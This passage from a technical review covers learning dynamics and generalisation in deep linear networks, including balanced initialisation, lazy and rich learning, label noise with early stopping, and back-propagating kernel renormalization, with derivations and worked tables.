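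- *Simple input correlations.* The inputs may have unequal variances as long as their principal directions are the $v_k$. With variance $d$ along $v_k$, the equation becomes $\tau\,du/dt=2u(s-du)$, which changes the endpoint to $s/d$ and leaves the early growth rate as it was. For other correlations the modes mix.
- *Separate modes.* The vectors of different modes must start perpendicular in the hidden layer. Small random weights satisfy this only roughly.
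- *Balance.* The lengths $a$ and $b$ must be equal. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* notes that a start near the origin makes this nearly true, and that the singular values of the different layers then stay almost identical along the whole path. Large or unbalanced starting weights lead to other learning curves.

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the subject back to Fukumizu, who in 1998 solved gradient flow exactly for balanced starting weights that need not line up with the data. Fukumizu's solution covers only one hidden layer, whereas the mode-by-mode solution extends to any depth.

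### Are mode strengths order parameters?

Mode strengths resemble order parameters in that, from an aligned start, they determine the network's input-output map and training loss at every moment. Unlike order parameters, they don't fluctuate even in a small system, because $u(t)$ is exact for any number of hidden units once the data and starting weights are given. They also differ in that their number can grow with the number of outputs, so they don't reduce the description to a fixed size.

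The formula doesn't contain the width $N$, the load $\alpha$ or the data density $\alpha_0$. Width still matters because a hidden layer of $N$ units can hold at most $N$ modes and, with random starting weights, the width affects how strong and how close to perpendicular the modes are at first. The networks in the MNIST depth experiment had $\alpha=50$ and $\alpha_0\approx64$, but neither number appears in the theory of their learning times.

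A network with a single output and whitened inputs has only one mode, so from an aligned start it learns the whole task along one sigmoid curve. A network can learn its strongest modes first only if it has several outputs or its inputs have unequal correlations.

A large limit does enter once the data contain noise, because noise changes the modes themselves. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of $k$ items that tend to share $m$ features, hidden in a big table of $P$ items and $M$ features that is otherwise random. Using random matrix theory, they show that what the network can recover of the category depends on a single combination,

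$$\mathcal C=\mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{km}{\sqrt{PM}},$$

where SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. If $\mathcal C$ is at most 1, the network doesn't learn the category at all. At an SNR of 1, in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has $\mathcal C\approx1.26$ and the network finds it. With 30 items and 30 features, $\mathcal C$ is about 0.71 and the category is lost in the noise.

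## How do the starting weights and noisy data change the course of learning?

Saxe and colleagues derived the sigmoid curve for weights that start small, aligned with the data and equally strong in both layers. They also assumed that the correlations in the training set are the true ones. In practice, the starting weights usually violate at least one of these conditions, and the data are noisy and often scarce.

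### What gradient flow conserves

For an aligned network, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant in every mode. A similar law holds for whole weight matrices, with no alignment at all. Multiply the gradient-flow equation for $W_1$ on the right by $W_1^\top$, and the one for $W_2$ on the left by $W_2^\top$. Both right-hand sides become $W_2^\top(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx})W_1^\top$. Adding each equation to its own transpose then shows that $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ change at the same rate, so their difference, the balance matrix

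$$B=W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top ,$$

keeps its starting value throughout training. The argument works for any data and any starting weights, and in a deeper network it works for every pair of adjacent layers. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives the version for single modes, in which the difference between the squared strengths of adjacent layers never changes.

Weights with $B=0$ are zero-balanced. The two layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and their directions in the hidden layer match. A more general case is $B=\delta I$, where one layer is stronger than the other by the same amount in every hidden direction. The second layer is stronger when $\delta$ is positive. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) call such weights λ-balanced in *From Lazy to Rich*, which writes λ for $\delta$.

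It is debatable how often real networks start this way. Dominé and colleagues show that a common random initialisation approaches $B=\delta I$ as the layers become infinitely wide, while *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect zero balance from practical initialisations. At a fixed width ratio $\kappa$, the eigenvalues of a random $W_1W_1^\top$ stay spread out like those of the random kernel, so $B$ doesn't approach a multiple of the identity.

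### An exact solution without alignment

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, start from Fukumizu's method. It stacks the two weight matrices into one and follows a product of the result:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}W_1^\top\\ W_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad QQ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}W_1^\top W_1&W_1^\top W_2^\top\\ W_2W_1&W_2W_2^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

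The lower left block is the function the network computes. The upper left block gives the similarities between the hidden layer's responses to different inputs.

With whitened inputs, the gradient of one layer contains $W_2^\top W_2$ and that of the other contains $W_1W_1^\top$. If $B=\delta I$, each of these is half of their sum, plus or minus $\delta/2$, and the sum is $Q^\top Q$. After this substitution the equation contains nothing but $QQ^\top$ and the data:

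$$\tau\frac{d}{dt}QQ^\top=F\,QQ^\top+QQ^\top F-(QQ^\top)^2,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}-\frac{\delta}{2}I&\Sigma_{yx}^\top\\ \Sigma_{yx}&\frac{\delta}{2}I\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a matrix Riccati equation, which has an explicit solution. If $Q_0$ is the starting value of $Q$, then

$$QQ^\top(t)=e^{Ft/\tau}Q_0\Bigl[I+\frac1\tau\int_0^t Q_0^\top e^{2Ft'/\tau}Q_0\,dt'\Bigr]^{-1}Q_0^\top e^{Ft/\tau}.$$

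The exponentials make the weights grow along the modes of the data, and the inverse stops the growth when the modes reach their final strength. For one mode with $\delta=0$ and strength $\sqrt\epsilon$ in both layers, the formula reduces to the sigmoid.

Fukumizu's solution requires whitened inputs, zero balance, equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and full rank for both the task and the starting function. Braun and colleagues drop the requirement of equal numbers and rewrite the formula with only decaying exponentials, so that a computer can evaluate it late in training. Dominé and colleagues allow any balance $\delta$, but the hidden width $N$ must equal the smaller of the number of inputs $N_0$ and the number of outputs $M$. The balance condition itself restricts the widths, because $W_2^\top W_2$ has rank $N$ when $\delta>0$, which requires at least $N$ outputs, while $\delta<0$ requires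 at least $N$ inputs. All three solutions are limited to one hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues use their solution to examine why the aligned formula works well from small random weights. In a network with two inputs and two outputs, they track the coupling between the first input pattern and the second output pattern, which should be zero at the end of training. From small random weights, it stays near zero throughout. From intermediate weights, it first grows because the network amplifies it along with the correct coupling, and then gradient descent removes it. For two modes of equal strength, the unwanted coupling peaks at about the time the network has half learned them.

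### Overall size and relative size

An aligned start makes it easy to see what $\delta$ does. The mode strength $u=ab$ obeys $\tau\,du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$, and $(a^2+b^2)^2=(b^2-a^2)^2+4a^2b^2$. Since $b^2-a^2=\delta$,

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{\delta^2+4u^2}\,(s-u).$$

At $\delta=0$ this is the sigmoid equation. If $|\delta|$ is much larger than $s$, the square root is nearly constant and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, $|\delta|/\tau$. The times to half strength for the earlier modes of strength 4 and 1, again starting at 0.001, are as follows.

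| Relative size $\delta$ | Strong mode ($s=4$) | Weak mode ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.04\tau$ | $3.45\tau$ |
| 1 | $0.33\tau$ | $0.60\tau$ |
| 10 | $0.067\tau$ | $0.069\tau$ |

The product of the layers starts equally small in all three cases, so its initial size doesn't explain the difference. At $\delta=10$ the network no longer learns the strong mode first. Some of the speedup would disappear in practice, because larger weights increase the curvature of the loss, which requires smaller gradient descent steps.

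The final weights also depend on $\delta$. Dominé and colleagues show that a mode of strength $s$ ends with a squared strength of $\sqrt{s^2+\delta^2/4}-\delta/2$ in the first layer and $\sqrt{s^2+\delta^2/4}+\delta/2$ in the second. For modes of strength 4 and 1, the squared strengths at $\delta=0$ are 4 and 1 in both layers, so both layers reflect the task. At $\delta=10$ they are 11.4 and 10.1 in the second layer, which are nearly equal, and 1.40 and 0.10 in the first. The first layer still distinguishes between the modes, but its weights are too small to have much effect on the tangent kernel, which describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel therefore stays nearly constant, which is the usual sign of lazy learning, even though the first layer has learned the structure of the task.

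Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a tree of living things, then taught them a new feature of one item by changing only the weights to that feature. Networks with $\delta\ge0$ extended the feature to related items. Those with a large negative $\delta$ did not, because their first layer has the larger weights and their hidden responses don't reflect the tree. Balanced weights are also the least sensitive to random noise added after training when there are as many inputs as outputs.

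Large starting weights usually lead to lazy learning too, but not always. Braun and colleagues trained a network on eight living things with eight features each, from three kinds of starting weights. Small random weights gave the usual stepwise learning and hidden similarities that matched the tree. Large random weights gave a fast exponential curve and hidden similarities that didn't match the tree. Large zero-balanced weights gave the fast curve and the matching similarities. In the zero-balanced case, $W_1^\top W_1$ ends at $\sum_k s_kv_kv_k^\top$ however large the starting weights are. Large random weights can't reach this state, because the two layers start with large mismatched parts and $B$ preserves the mismatch. Width doesn't determine whether learning is lazy either. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* points out that suitable starting weights can produce lazy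 learning in a narrow network and prevent it in an infinitely wide one.

Zero balance stalls training when a network has learned a mode of strength $s$ and the target changes to $-s$. With $a=b$ the strength is $a^2$, which can't be negative, so gradient flow converges to the saddle at zero. Braun and colleagues found that rounding errors let a simulated network escape, but only after a long delay. With $\delta\ne0$ the two layers can't both reach zero, so training passes the saddle and reaches the new target.

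### Learning that starts lazy and becomes rich

The sign of $\delta$ matters when the hidden layer is narrow. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve the extreme case of a single hidden unit, $f(x)=r\,w^\top x$, with readout weight $r$ and input weights $w$. The conserved quantity is $\delta=r^2-\|w\|^2$. If the layers have different learning rates, each squared term is multiplied by the rate of the other layer, so a change of learning rates can have the same effect as a change of sizes. With equal rates, the product $\theta=rw$ moves according to

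$$\tau\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\left[\frac{k+\delta}{2}I+\frac{k-\delta}{2}\frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\|\theta\|^2}\right]\nabla_\theta\mathcal L,\qquad k=\sqrt{\delta^2+4\|\theta\|^2},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the squared loss.

When $\delta$ is large and positive, the bracket is close to $\delta I$ and the network learns like ordinary linear regression. Kunin and colleagues call this an upstream start, because most of the learning happens in the earlier layer. When $\delta$ is large and negative (a downstream start), only the second term remains, so $\theta$ can at first change only in length. The network fits the data as well as it can along $\theta$'s initial direction, and then $\theta$ slowly rotates.

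The delay can be very long. With whitened inputs, a target $\theta$ of length 1, a tiny starting $\theta$ whose cosine with the target is 0.1, and $\delta=-100$, the fast phase lasts about $\tau/100$ and removes only 1% of the reducible loss. The cosine then takes about $300\tau$ to reach 0.9. With $\delta=+100$, the network learns the whole task in a few hundredths of $\tau$.

Wider networks show the same behaviour when the layer with large weights can't express the task. If that is the first layer and it has fewer units than there are inputs, the hidden responses miss some input directions, and the network must rotate the large weights to reach them. Networks that narrow from input to output are therefore lazy for large positive $\delta$ and have a delayed rich phase for large negative $\delta$. The signs are reversed for networks that widen. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both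 the input and the output, Kunin and colleagues find lazy learning for both large positive and large negative $\delta$.

Balance also affects which solution a network finds when $P<N_0$. With a single hidden unit and vanishing starting weights, balanced and upstream starts lead to the minimum-norm interpolant $\theta_*$, while a strongly downstream start leads to an interpolant that partly keeps the initial direction.

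Linear networks learn features quickly only when their layers are balanced, but ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, can do so without balanced layers. Their small input weights can change direction quickly, which changes the inputs each unit responds to. In Kunin and colleagues' simulations of a ReLU student with 100 inputs learning from a narrower ReLU teacher, a small upstream start led to fast feature learning and the lowest test loss.

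Weight decay can also end a lazy phase. It shrinks all weights at a constant rate and therefore shrinks $B$ exponentially, so an unbalanced network gradually becomes balanced. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) derives the timing for networks in which each input has its own weights. From a large starting scale $c$, such a network first fits the data as plain regression does, within a time of order $1/c^2$. After a time of about $2\ln c$ divided by the strength of the decay, it switches abruptly to a sparse solution that uses few inputs. When data is scarce, the first solution generalises badly, so test performance can improve suddenly long after the training error has reached zero, which is called grokking.

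### Noisy labels and a limited number of examples

If the training labels contain noise, a network that fits them perfectly also fits the noise, and longer training can increase the test error. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) calculates this effect as $P$ and $N_0$ grow at a fixed ratio $\alpha_0$.

They begin, as Krogh and Hertz did, with a linear neuron (the student) that learns from a linear teacher. The input components are independent Gaussians of variance $1/N_0$, the teacher's weights have variance $\sigma_w^2$, and its labels contain noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR}=\sigma_w^2/\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Let $d_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{xx}$, and let $z_i$ and $\bar z_i$ be the student's and the teacher's weights along the corresponding eigenvectors. Each direction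 learns independently:

$$\bar z_i-z_i(t)=\bigl(\bar z_i-z_i(0)\bigr)e^{-d_it/\tau}-\frac{\epsilon_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}\bigl(1-e^{-d_it/\tau}\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the label noise that falls in direction $i$. The first term is the part of the teacher that the student hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks. The second term is fitted noise, and it grows. From zero starting weights the expected test error is

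$$\frac{E(t)}{\sigma_w^2}=\left\langle e^{-2dt/\tau}+\frac{(1-e^{-dt/\tau})^2}{d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}\right\rangle_{\!d}+\frac1{\mathrm{SNR}},$$

with an average over all $N_0$ eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of zero contributes a constant 1, since nothing happens in that direction.

Small nonzero eigenvalues increase the error most, because the noise term contains $1/d$. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, fitting label noise along it requires a large weight, which then causes large errors on new inputs that do vary in that direction. These directions are also the slowest to train.

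How many there are depends on $\alpha_0$. In the proportional limit the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. It covers the same range as in Krogh and Hertz's analysis, with density

$$\rho(d)=\frac{\sqrt{(d_+-d)(d-d_-)}}{2\pi d},\qquad d_\pm=(\sqrt{\alpha_0}\pm1)^2,$$

plus, if $\alpha_0<1$, a fraction $1-\alpha_0$ of eigenvalues that are exactly zero. At $\alpha_0=1$ the density diverges at zero, so there are many tiny eigenvalues, whereas on either side of 1 there are none. Averaging over this distribution gives the error after endless training:

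$$\frac{E(\infty)}{\sigma_w^2}=\begin{cases}1-\alpha_0+\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}\,(1-\alpha_0)}&\alpha_0<1,\\[2mm]\dfrac{\alpha_0}{\mathrm{SNR}\,(\alpha_0-1)}&\alpha_0>1.\end{cases}$$

The next table gives errors for an SNR of 5, in units of $\sigma_w^2$. An untrained student with zero weights has an error of 1.2. The last column is for training with the best possible L2 penalty, a term added to the loss in proportion to the squared length of the weights. When the noise, inputs and teacher weights are Gaussian, no algorithm has a lower expected error than training with this penalty.

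| Data density $\alpha_0$ | Error after endless training | Error with the best L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 2.20 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

At $\alpha_0=0.9$, training indefinitely makes the student worse than an untrained one, and also worse than a student with fewer examples ($\alpha_0=0.5$). With the best penalty, more data always help, so the peak comes from how the student trains, not from a lack of information.

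Advani and colleagues simulated 20 students with 300 inputs at $\alpha_0=\frac12$, 1 and 2, with an SNR of 5 and zero starting weights. The training and test errors followed the formulas closely throughout training.

### Early stopping and small starting weights

Stopping the training early removes the peak almost as well as the best penalty does. At an SNR of 5, Advani and colleagues find that the error at the best stopping time is at most three per cent higher. For a single direction the best stopping time is

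$$t_{\mathrm{opt}}=\frac{\tau}{d}\ln(1+d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}).$$

The optimal stopping time for a direction grows only logarithmically with the SNR unless $d$ is tiny. At an SNR of 5, it is $0.76\tau$ for $d=4$ and $1.8\tau$ for $d=1$, and it never exceeds $5\tau$ however small $d$ gets. Fitting the noise in a direction with $d=0.01$, however, takes about $100\tau$, so a single stopping time is a good compromise for all directions.

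Early stopping works only if the starting weights are small. When $\alpha_0<1$, the student's weights never change along a fraction $1-\alpha_0$ of the directions, which Advani and colleagues call the frozen subspace. Starting weights with variance $\sigma_0^2$ raise the error from this subspace from $(1-\alpha_0)\sigma_w^2$ to $(1-\alpha_0)(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_0^2)$. With half as many examples as inputs, and student and teacher weights that both start with variance 1, this error doubles from 0.5 to 1. When $\alpha_0>1$ there is no frozen subspace, and at high SNR the starting weights have little effect.

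The theory also helps explain why networks can memorise noisy labels without much extra training. The time to reach a small training error depends mainly on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and only logarithmically on the noise. At $\alpha_0=\frac12$, Advani and colleagues' formula gives an estimated time to reach a training error of 0.001 of $33\tau$ at an SNR of 5 and $41\tau$ at an SNR of 1.

### Hidden layers add a common clock

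To extend the theory to deep linear networks with one output, Advani and colleagues assume that every matrix after the first has rank one, which training from small weights approximately produces. The product vector is then $\theta=gz$, where $z$ comes from the first layer and the number $g$ from all later layers together. If $c_i$ is the correlation between the labels and the inputs along eigenvector $i$,

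$$\tau\frac{dz_i}{dt}=g\,(c_i-g\,d_iz_i),\qquad \tau\frac{dg}{dt}=L\,g^{\,2-2/L}\sum_i z_i\,(c_i-g\,d_iz_i).$$

These are $N_0+1$ equations for any depth and width. The factor $g$ multiplies the learning speed in every direction, and it starts small and then grows. Directions with small eigenvalues still train last, and those with zero eigenvalues never train. In simulations from small random weights, the test error of the full network followed the reduced equations at several depths. A deep linear student therefore behaves much like a single neuron, but its starting weights are harder to choose, because small weights make a deep network very slow to start and large ones harm generalisation when data are scarce.

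The load $\alpha$ doesn't appear in these equations, but it matters when the first layer isn't trained. Advani and colleagues gave students a fixed random first layer of ReLU units and trained only the readout, on 300 examples from a teacher with 15 inputs, 30 ReLU units and an SNR of 1. The hidden responses act as the inputs to a single linear neuron, so the number of hidden units replaces $N_0$ in the load. Overtraining was worst with about 300 hidden units, where $\alpha=1$, even though $\alpha_0=20$ is far from the peak of the linear theory. The largest student, with 16,326 hidden units, did best with early stopping, but after very long training the best student had only about 60.

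### How noise changes the modes

In a network with many outputs, noise in the large matrix of input-output correlations can cause errors in the learned map even when all the input eigenvalues are equal. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) uses $P=N_0$ perpendicular inputs of unit length, so every $d_i$ is 1. The data density is also 1, but there is no divergence because none of the eigenvalues are small.

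Their teacher is a linear map with only a few modes, of strengths $\bar s$. The student sees $\Sigma_{yx}$, which is the teacher's matrix plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $1/N_0$ in every entry. With this scaling, $\bar s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of a mode. Let $N_0$ and $M$ grow at a fixed ratio $A=M/N_0\le1$. Noise alone produces singular values between $1-\sqrt A$ and $1+\sqrt A$. A teacher mode rises above this range only if $\bar s>A^{1/4}$, and the strength the student sees is then

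$$\hat s=\frac{\sqrt{(1+\bar s^2)(A+\bar s^2)}}{\bar s}.$$

The noise inflates the mode, because $\hat s$ is always larger than $\bar s$. It also rotates the patterns. The overlap $O$, the product of the cosines between true and observed patterns at the input and at the output, satisfies

$$O^2=\left[1-\frac{A(1+\bar s^2)}{\bar s^2(A+\bar s^2)}\right]\left[1-\frac{A+\bar s^2}{\bar s^2(1+\bar s^2)}\right].$$

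Below the threshold, $O$ is zero, so the top mode of the training data contains no information about the teacher's mode, much as small categories could not be distinguished from the noise in Saxe and colleagues' example.

The student learns the observed modes along the usual sigmoid curves, strongest first. A strong signal therefore comes before the noise. Until the student begins to learn noise modes, its test error on a teacher with one mode, relative to the teacher's own variance, is

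$$\frac{u^2-2u\bar sO+\bar s^2}{\bar s^2},$$

where $u$ is the student's current strength. The minimum is $1-O^2$, at $u=\bar sO$. The table shows the values for 100 inputs and 50 outputs, where the threshold is 0.84 and the strongest noise mode has strength 1.71. The times are for a starting strength of 0.001.

| True strength $\bar s$ | Observed strength $\hat s$ | Overlap $O$ | Best test error | Time to half strength |
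|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | hidden in the noise | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.92 | $2.2\tau$ |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 0.33 | $1.6\tau$ |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 0.16 | $1.2\tau$ |

The strongest noise mode reaches half strength at $2.2\tau$. A signal of strength 3 is learned early enough that training can stop well before then, but a signal of strength 1 is learned at the same time as the noise, even though it is above the threshold. If a full-rank student trains to the end on a teacher of strength 3, it fits all the noise and its test error rises to about 5.6, far worse than always predicting zero.

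Lampinen and Ganguli tested the theory on students with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, and teachers with one or three modes. The formulas matched aligned students very closely. Randomly initialised students learned somewhat later, and those with three hidden layers much later, but their lowest test errors were nearly the same. Once a student can express the teacher, its lowest test error depends on the task and hardly at all on the student's size. Networks of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, also learned in stages, but began overfitting earlier than the linear networks.

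Early stopping is not quite optimal when the teacher has several modes, because by the time the student learns a weaker mode, it has already raised the stronger ones to their inflated strengths. Lampinen and Ganguli describe a better method that uses no gradient descent. For each singular value above the noise range, it works out the true strength $\bar s$ and replaces the observed strength with $\bar sO$. It sets all other singular values to zero.

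The theory also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Random labels with the same total variance spread the signal over all the modes. With a teacher of strength 3, this lowers the top singular value from 3.25 to about 1.85, so the first mode reaches half strength at $2.0\tau$ instead of $1.2\tau$.

A signal too weak to learn by itself may become learnable alongside a related task. Lampinen and Ganguli train one student on two tasks with the same inputs and separate outputs. If both tasks depend on the same input pattern, their strengths combine. A task at the threshold of 0.84, paired with one of strength 3, forms a joint mode of strength 3.1, well above the joint threshold of 1. The combined strength doesn't depend on the output patterns. A partner with a poorly matched input pattern harms the learning of a task that is already strong.

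Two later papers apply this kind of threshold to training. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), the random starting weights act as the noise, and a signal mode separates from them once gradient updates have made it strong enough. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a linear student whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Depending on how uneven the inputs are and how strong the signal is, the teacher's mode can stay hidden in the noise, emerge permanently, or emerge temporarily and sink back as the student fits more of the noise.

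## How can a trained network be summarised by one number?

Li and Sompolinsky calculate the posterior directly, instead of describing how gradient descent changes a network over time. For a deep linear network with one output, they find that only one unknown remains in the proportional limit, a number $u_0$ called the renormalization factor. The network then predicts like a Gaussian process whose kernel is the raw-input kernel $K_0$ multiplied by the constant $u_0^L$.

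Li and Sompolinsky published the method in *Physical Review X* in 2021 under the name back-propagating kernel renormalization. It integrates the weights out of the partition function one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Integrating out a layer's weights means summing over all their possible values and keeping only their average effect on the remaining variables. Here, that effect is to multiply the kernel of the layer below by a number, and this multiplication is the renormalization.

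### Integrating out the readout

Fix the hidden weights for the moment. The output for training example $\mu$ is $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_i x_{i,L}^\mu$, where $x_{i,L}^\mu$ is the response of unit $i$ in the top hidden layer. Under the prior, the readout weights $a_i$ are independent Gaussians of variance $\sigma^2$, so the $P$ outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K_L$, the kernel of the top layer. Squared loss at temperature $T$ has the same effect as Gaussian label noise of variance $T$. The integral over the readout weights is therefore the probability density of the labels under a Gaussian distribution:

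$$Z_L\propto\exp\Bigl[-\tfrac12y^\top(K_L+TI)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(K_L+TI)\Bigr].$$

The Gaussian prior on the hidden weights multiplies this expression. The first term favours hidden weights that let small readout weights produce the labels. The determinant penalises kernels that spread their probability over a large volume of possible label vectors.

The next step is to integrate over the top hidden matrix $W_L$, but the inverse and the determinant both contain it. Li and Sompolinsky therefore rewrite the Gaussian density as an integral over an auxiliary vector $t$, with one entry per example:

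$$Z_L\propto\int dt\,\exp\Bigl[i\,t^\top y-\tfrac12t^\top(K_L+TI)\,t\Bigr].$$

This is the usual Fourier representation of a Gaussian. The kernel now appears without an inverse, so the exponent is quadratic in $W_L$.

### How a scalar replaces a weight matrix

Each unit in the top hidden layer has its own vector of incoming weights. For a fixed $t$, the sum $\sum_\mu t_\mu x_{i,L}^\mu$ is therefore a Gaussian number with variance $t^\top K_{L-1}t$, independent for each unit. The quantity $t^\top K_Lt$ is $\sigma^2/N$ times the sum of the squares of these $N$ numbers. Averaging over $W_L$ gives $N$ identical factors:

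$$\Bigl\langle e^{-\frac12t^\top K_Lt}\Bigr\rangle_{W_L}=(1+h)^{-N/2},\qquad h=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,t^\top K_{L-1}t .$$

All $N^2$ weights of $W_L$ have gone, and only $h$ remains. But $h$ contains $t$, and the power $-N/2$ means that the integral over $t$ is no longer Gaussian. Li and Sompolinsky solve this problem with another auxiliary variable, a positive number $u$. Their step is equivalent to the identity

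$$(1+h)^{-N/2}\propto\int_0^\infty\frac{du}{u}\,\exp\Bigl[\frac N2\log u-\frac{N}{2\sigma^2}u-\frac u2\,t^\top K_{L-1}t\Bigr].$$

The exponent is again quadratic in $t$, but the kernel $K_{L-1}$ is now multiplied by $u$. Integrating over $t$ gives the same expression as before, with $uK_{L-1}$ in place of $K_L$.

*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under the prior, $u/\sigma^2$ is distributed as the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussian variables. Apart from the fixed $\sigma^2$, this average is the factor by which a random layer multiplies the squared length of a signal. Baglioni and colleagues note that this factor has the same distribution for every $t$ and every kernel below, which is why one number can replace a whole matrix.

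Now let $T$ go to zero. The terms of the exponent that contain $u$, with their sign reversed, are

$$\frac{N}{2\sigma^2}u-\frac N2\log u+\frac P2\log u+\frac{1}{2u}\,y^\top K_{L-1}^{-1}y .$$

Every term grows in proportion to $N$ or $P$. When both are large, nearly the whole integral comes from values of $u$ very close to the minimum of this expression. Physicists call such a point a saddle point, because it is a minimum along the real axis but a maximum along the imaginary one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

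$$1-\frac{u}{\sigma^2}=\alpha\Bigl(1-\frac{r_{L-1}}{u}\Bigr),\qquad r_{L-1}=\frac1P\,y^\top K_{L-1}^{-1}y .$$

So $u$ enters as an integration variable and ends up as an order parameter.

### Down to the input

$u$ still depends on the remaining hidden weights through $K_{L-1}$. But $K_{L-1}$ depends on $W_{L-1}$ in the same way that $K_L$ depended on $W_L$, so the same steps remove $W_{L-1}$ and produce another scalar. The product of the two scalars multiplies $K_{L-2}$. Li and Sompolinsky solve for both scalars at the new saddle point, where the two are equal because they enter the exponent in the same way.

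After $L$ rounds no weights are left. The input kernel $K_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{N_0}X^\top X$ carries $L$ equal factors, whose common value satisfies

$$1-\frac{u_0}{\sigma^2}=\alpha\Bigl(1-\frac{r_0}{u_0^L}\Bigr),\qquad r_0=\frac1P\,y^\top K_0^{-1}y .$$

The left side measures how far $u_0$ is from $\sigma^2$, its most likely value under the prior and its value at infinite width. The bracket on the right measures the mismatch between the size of the labels and the renormalized kernel. If the labels came from a Gaussian with covariance $u_0^LK_0$, then $\frac1Py^\top(u_0^LK_0)^{-1}y=r_0/u_0^L$ would be close to 1 and the bracket close to zero. The load $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two sides. For any positive load, $u_0$ therefore lies between $\sigma^2$ and $r_0^{1/L}$ unless these are equal, and it moves towards $r_0^{1/L}$ as the load grows.

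Li and Sompolinsky call $r_0$ the mean squared readout of the input layer, because it is proportional to the squared length of the readout weights needed to fit the labels directly from the inputs. In terms of the minimum-norm interpolant $\theta_*$,

$$r_0=\frac{\|\theta_*\|^2}{\sigma^2\alpha_0}=\frac{\nu}{\sigma^2},\qquad \nu=\frac{\|\theta_*\|^2}{\alpha_0}.$$

The signal scale $\nu$ depends only on the data. In a network with no hidden layers, the part of $\theta$ within the span of the training inputs has an average squared length of $\sigma^2\alpha_0$ under the prior. So $r_0$ is the ratio of the squared length needed to fit the data to this prior average.

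The derivation averages only over the weights. The inputs and labels enter as a fixed matrix $K_0$ and a fixed vector $y$, so Li and Sompolinsky don't need to assume anything about their statistics. But the theory requires $K_0$ to be invertible, which restricts it to $\alpha_0<1$ at zero temperature. The saddle-point step also requires the data-dependent terms to grow in proportion to $P$, which Bassetti and colleagues consider reasonable to expect under suitable conditions on the data.

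### A worked example

With one hidden layer and $\sigma=1$, the equation is quadratic and its positive solution is

$$u_0=\tfrac12\Bigl[1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha r_0}\Bigr].$$

| Load $\alpha$ | Width for 500 examples | $u_0$ when $r_0=0.25$ | $u_0$ when $r_0=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.37 | 2.37 |
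| 10 | 50 | 0.27 | 3.26 |

At a width of 1,000, $u_0$ can be as low as 0.68, even though the prior makes such a value very unlikely. Under the prior, $u$ is the average of 1,000 squared Gaussians, so it has mean 1 and standard deviation of about 0.045. According to Baglioni and colleagues, the prior density at $u$ is lower than at 1 by a factor of about $e^{\frac N2(u-1-\ln u)}$, which is about $e^{32}$ for $u=0.68$ and $N=1000$. However, the density of the 500 labels under the kernel $uK_0$ is about $e^{66}$ times higher at $u=0.68$ than at $u=1$, which outweighs the lower prior density.

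If the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays at 500, the first factor grows without limit and the second stays the same. $u_0$ therefore returns to 1, which removes the effect of the labels.

### What happens to the predictions

To obtain predictions, Li and Sompolinsky add a new input $x$ to the calculation as an example without a label. The same scalar then multiplies the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs. At zero temperature, the mean and variance of the prediction are

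$$\langle f(x)\rangle=k_0^\top K_0^{-1}y,\qquad \langle\delta f(x)^2\rangle=u_0^L\Bigl(K_0(x,x)-k_0^\top K_0^{-1}k_0\Bigr),$$

where $k_0$ lists the input-kernel similarities between $x$ and the training inputs.

The mean prediction contains one kernel and one inverse kernel, so the factor $u_0^L$ cancels. The mean equals $\theta_*^\top x$, the prediction of the minimum-norm interpolant, for any width, depth or $\sigma$, including in the infinite-width theory. The variance is linear in the kernel, so it keeps the factor, which is $u_0^L$ at finite load and $\sigma^{2L}$ at infinite width.

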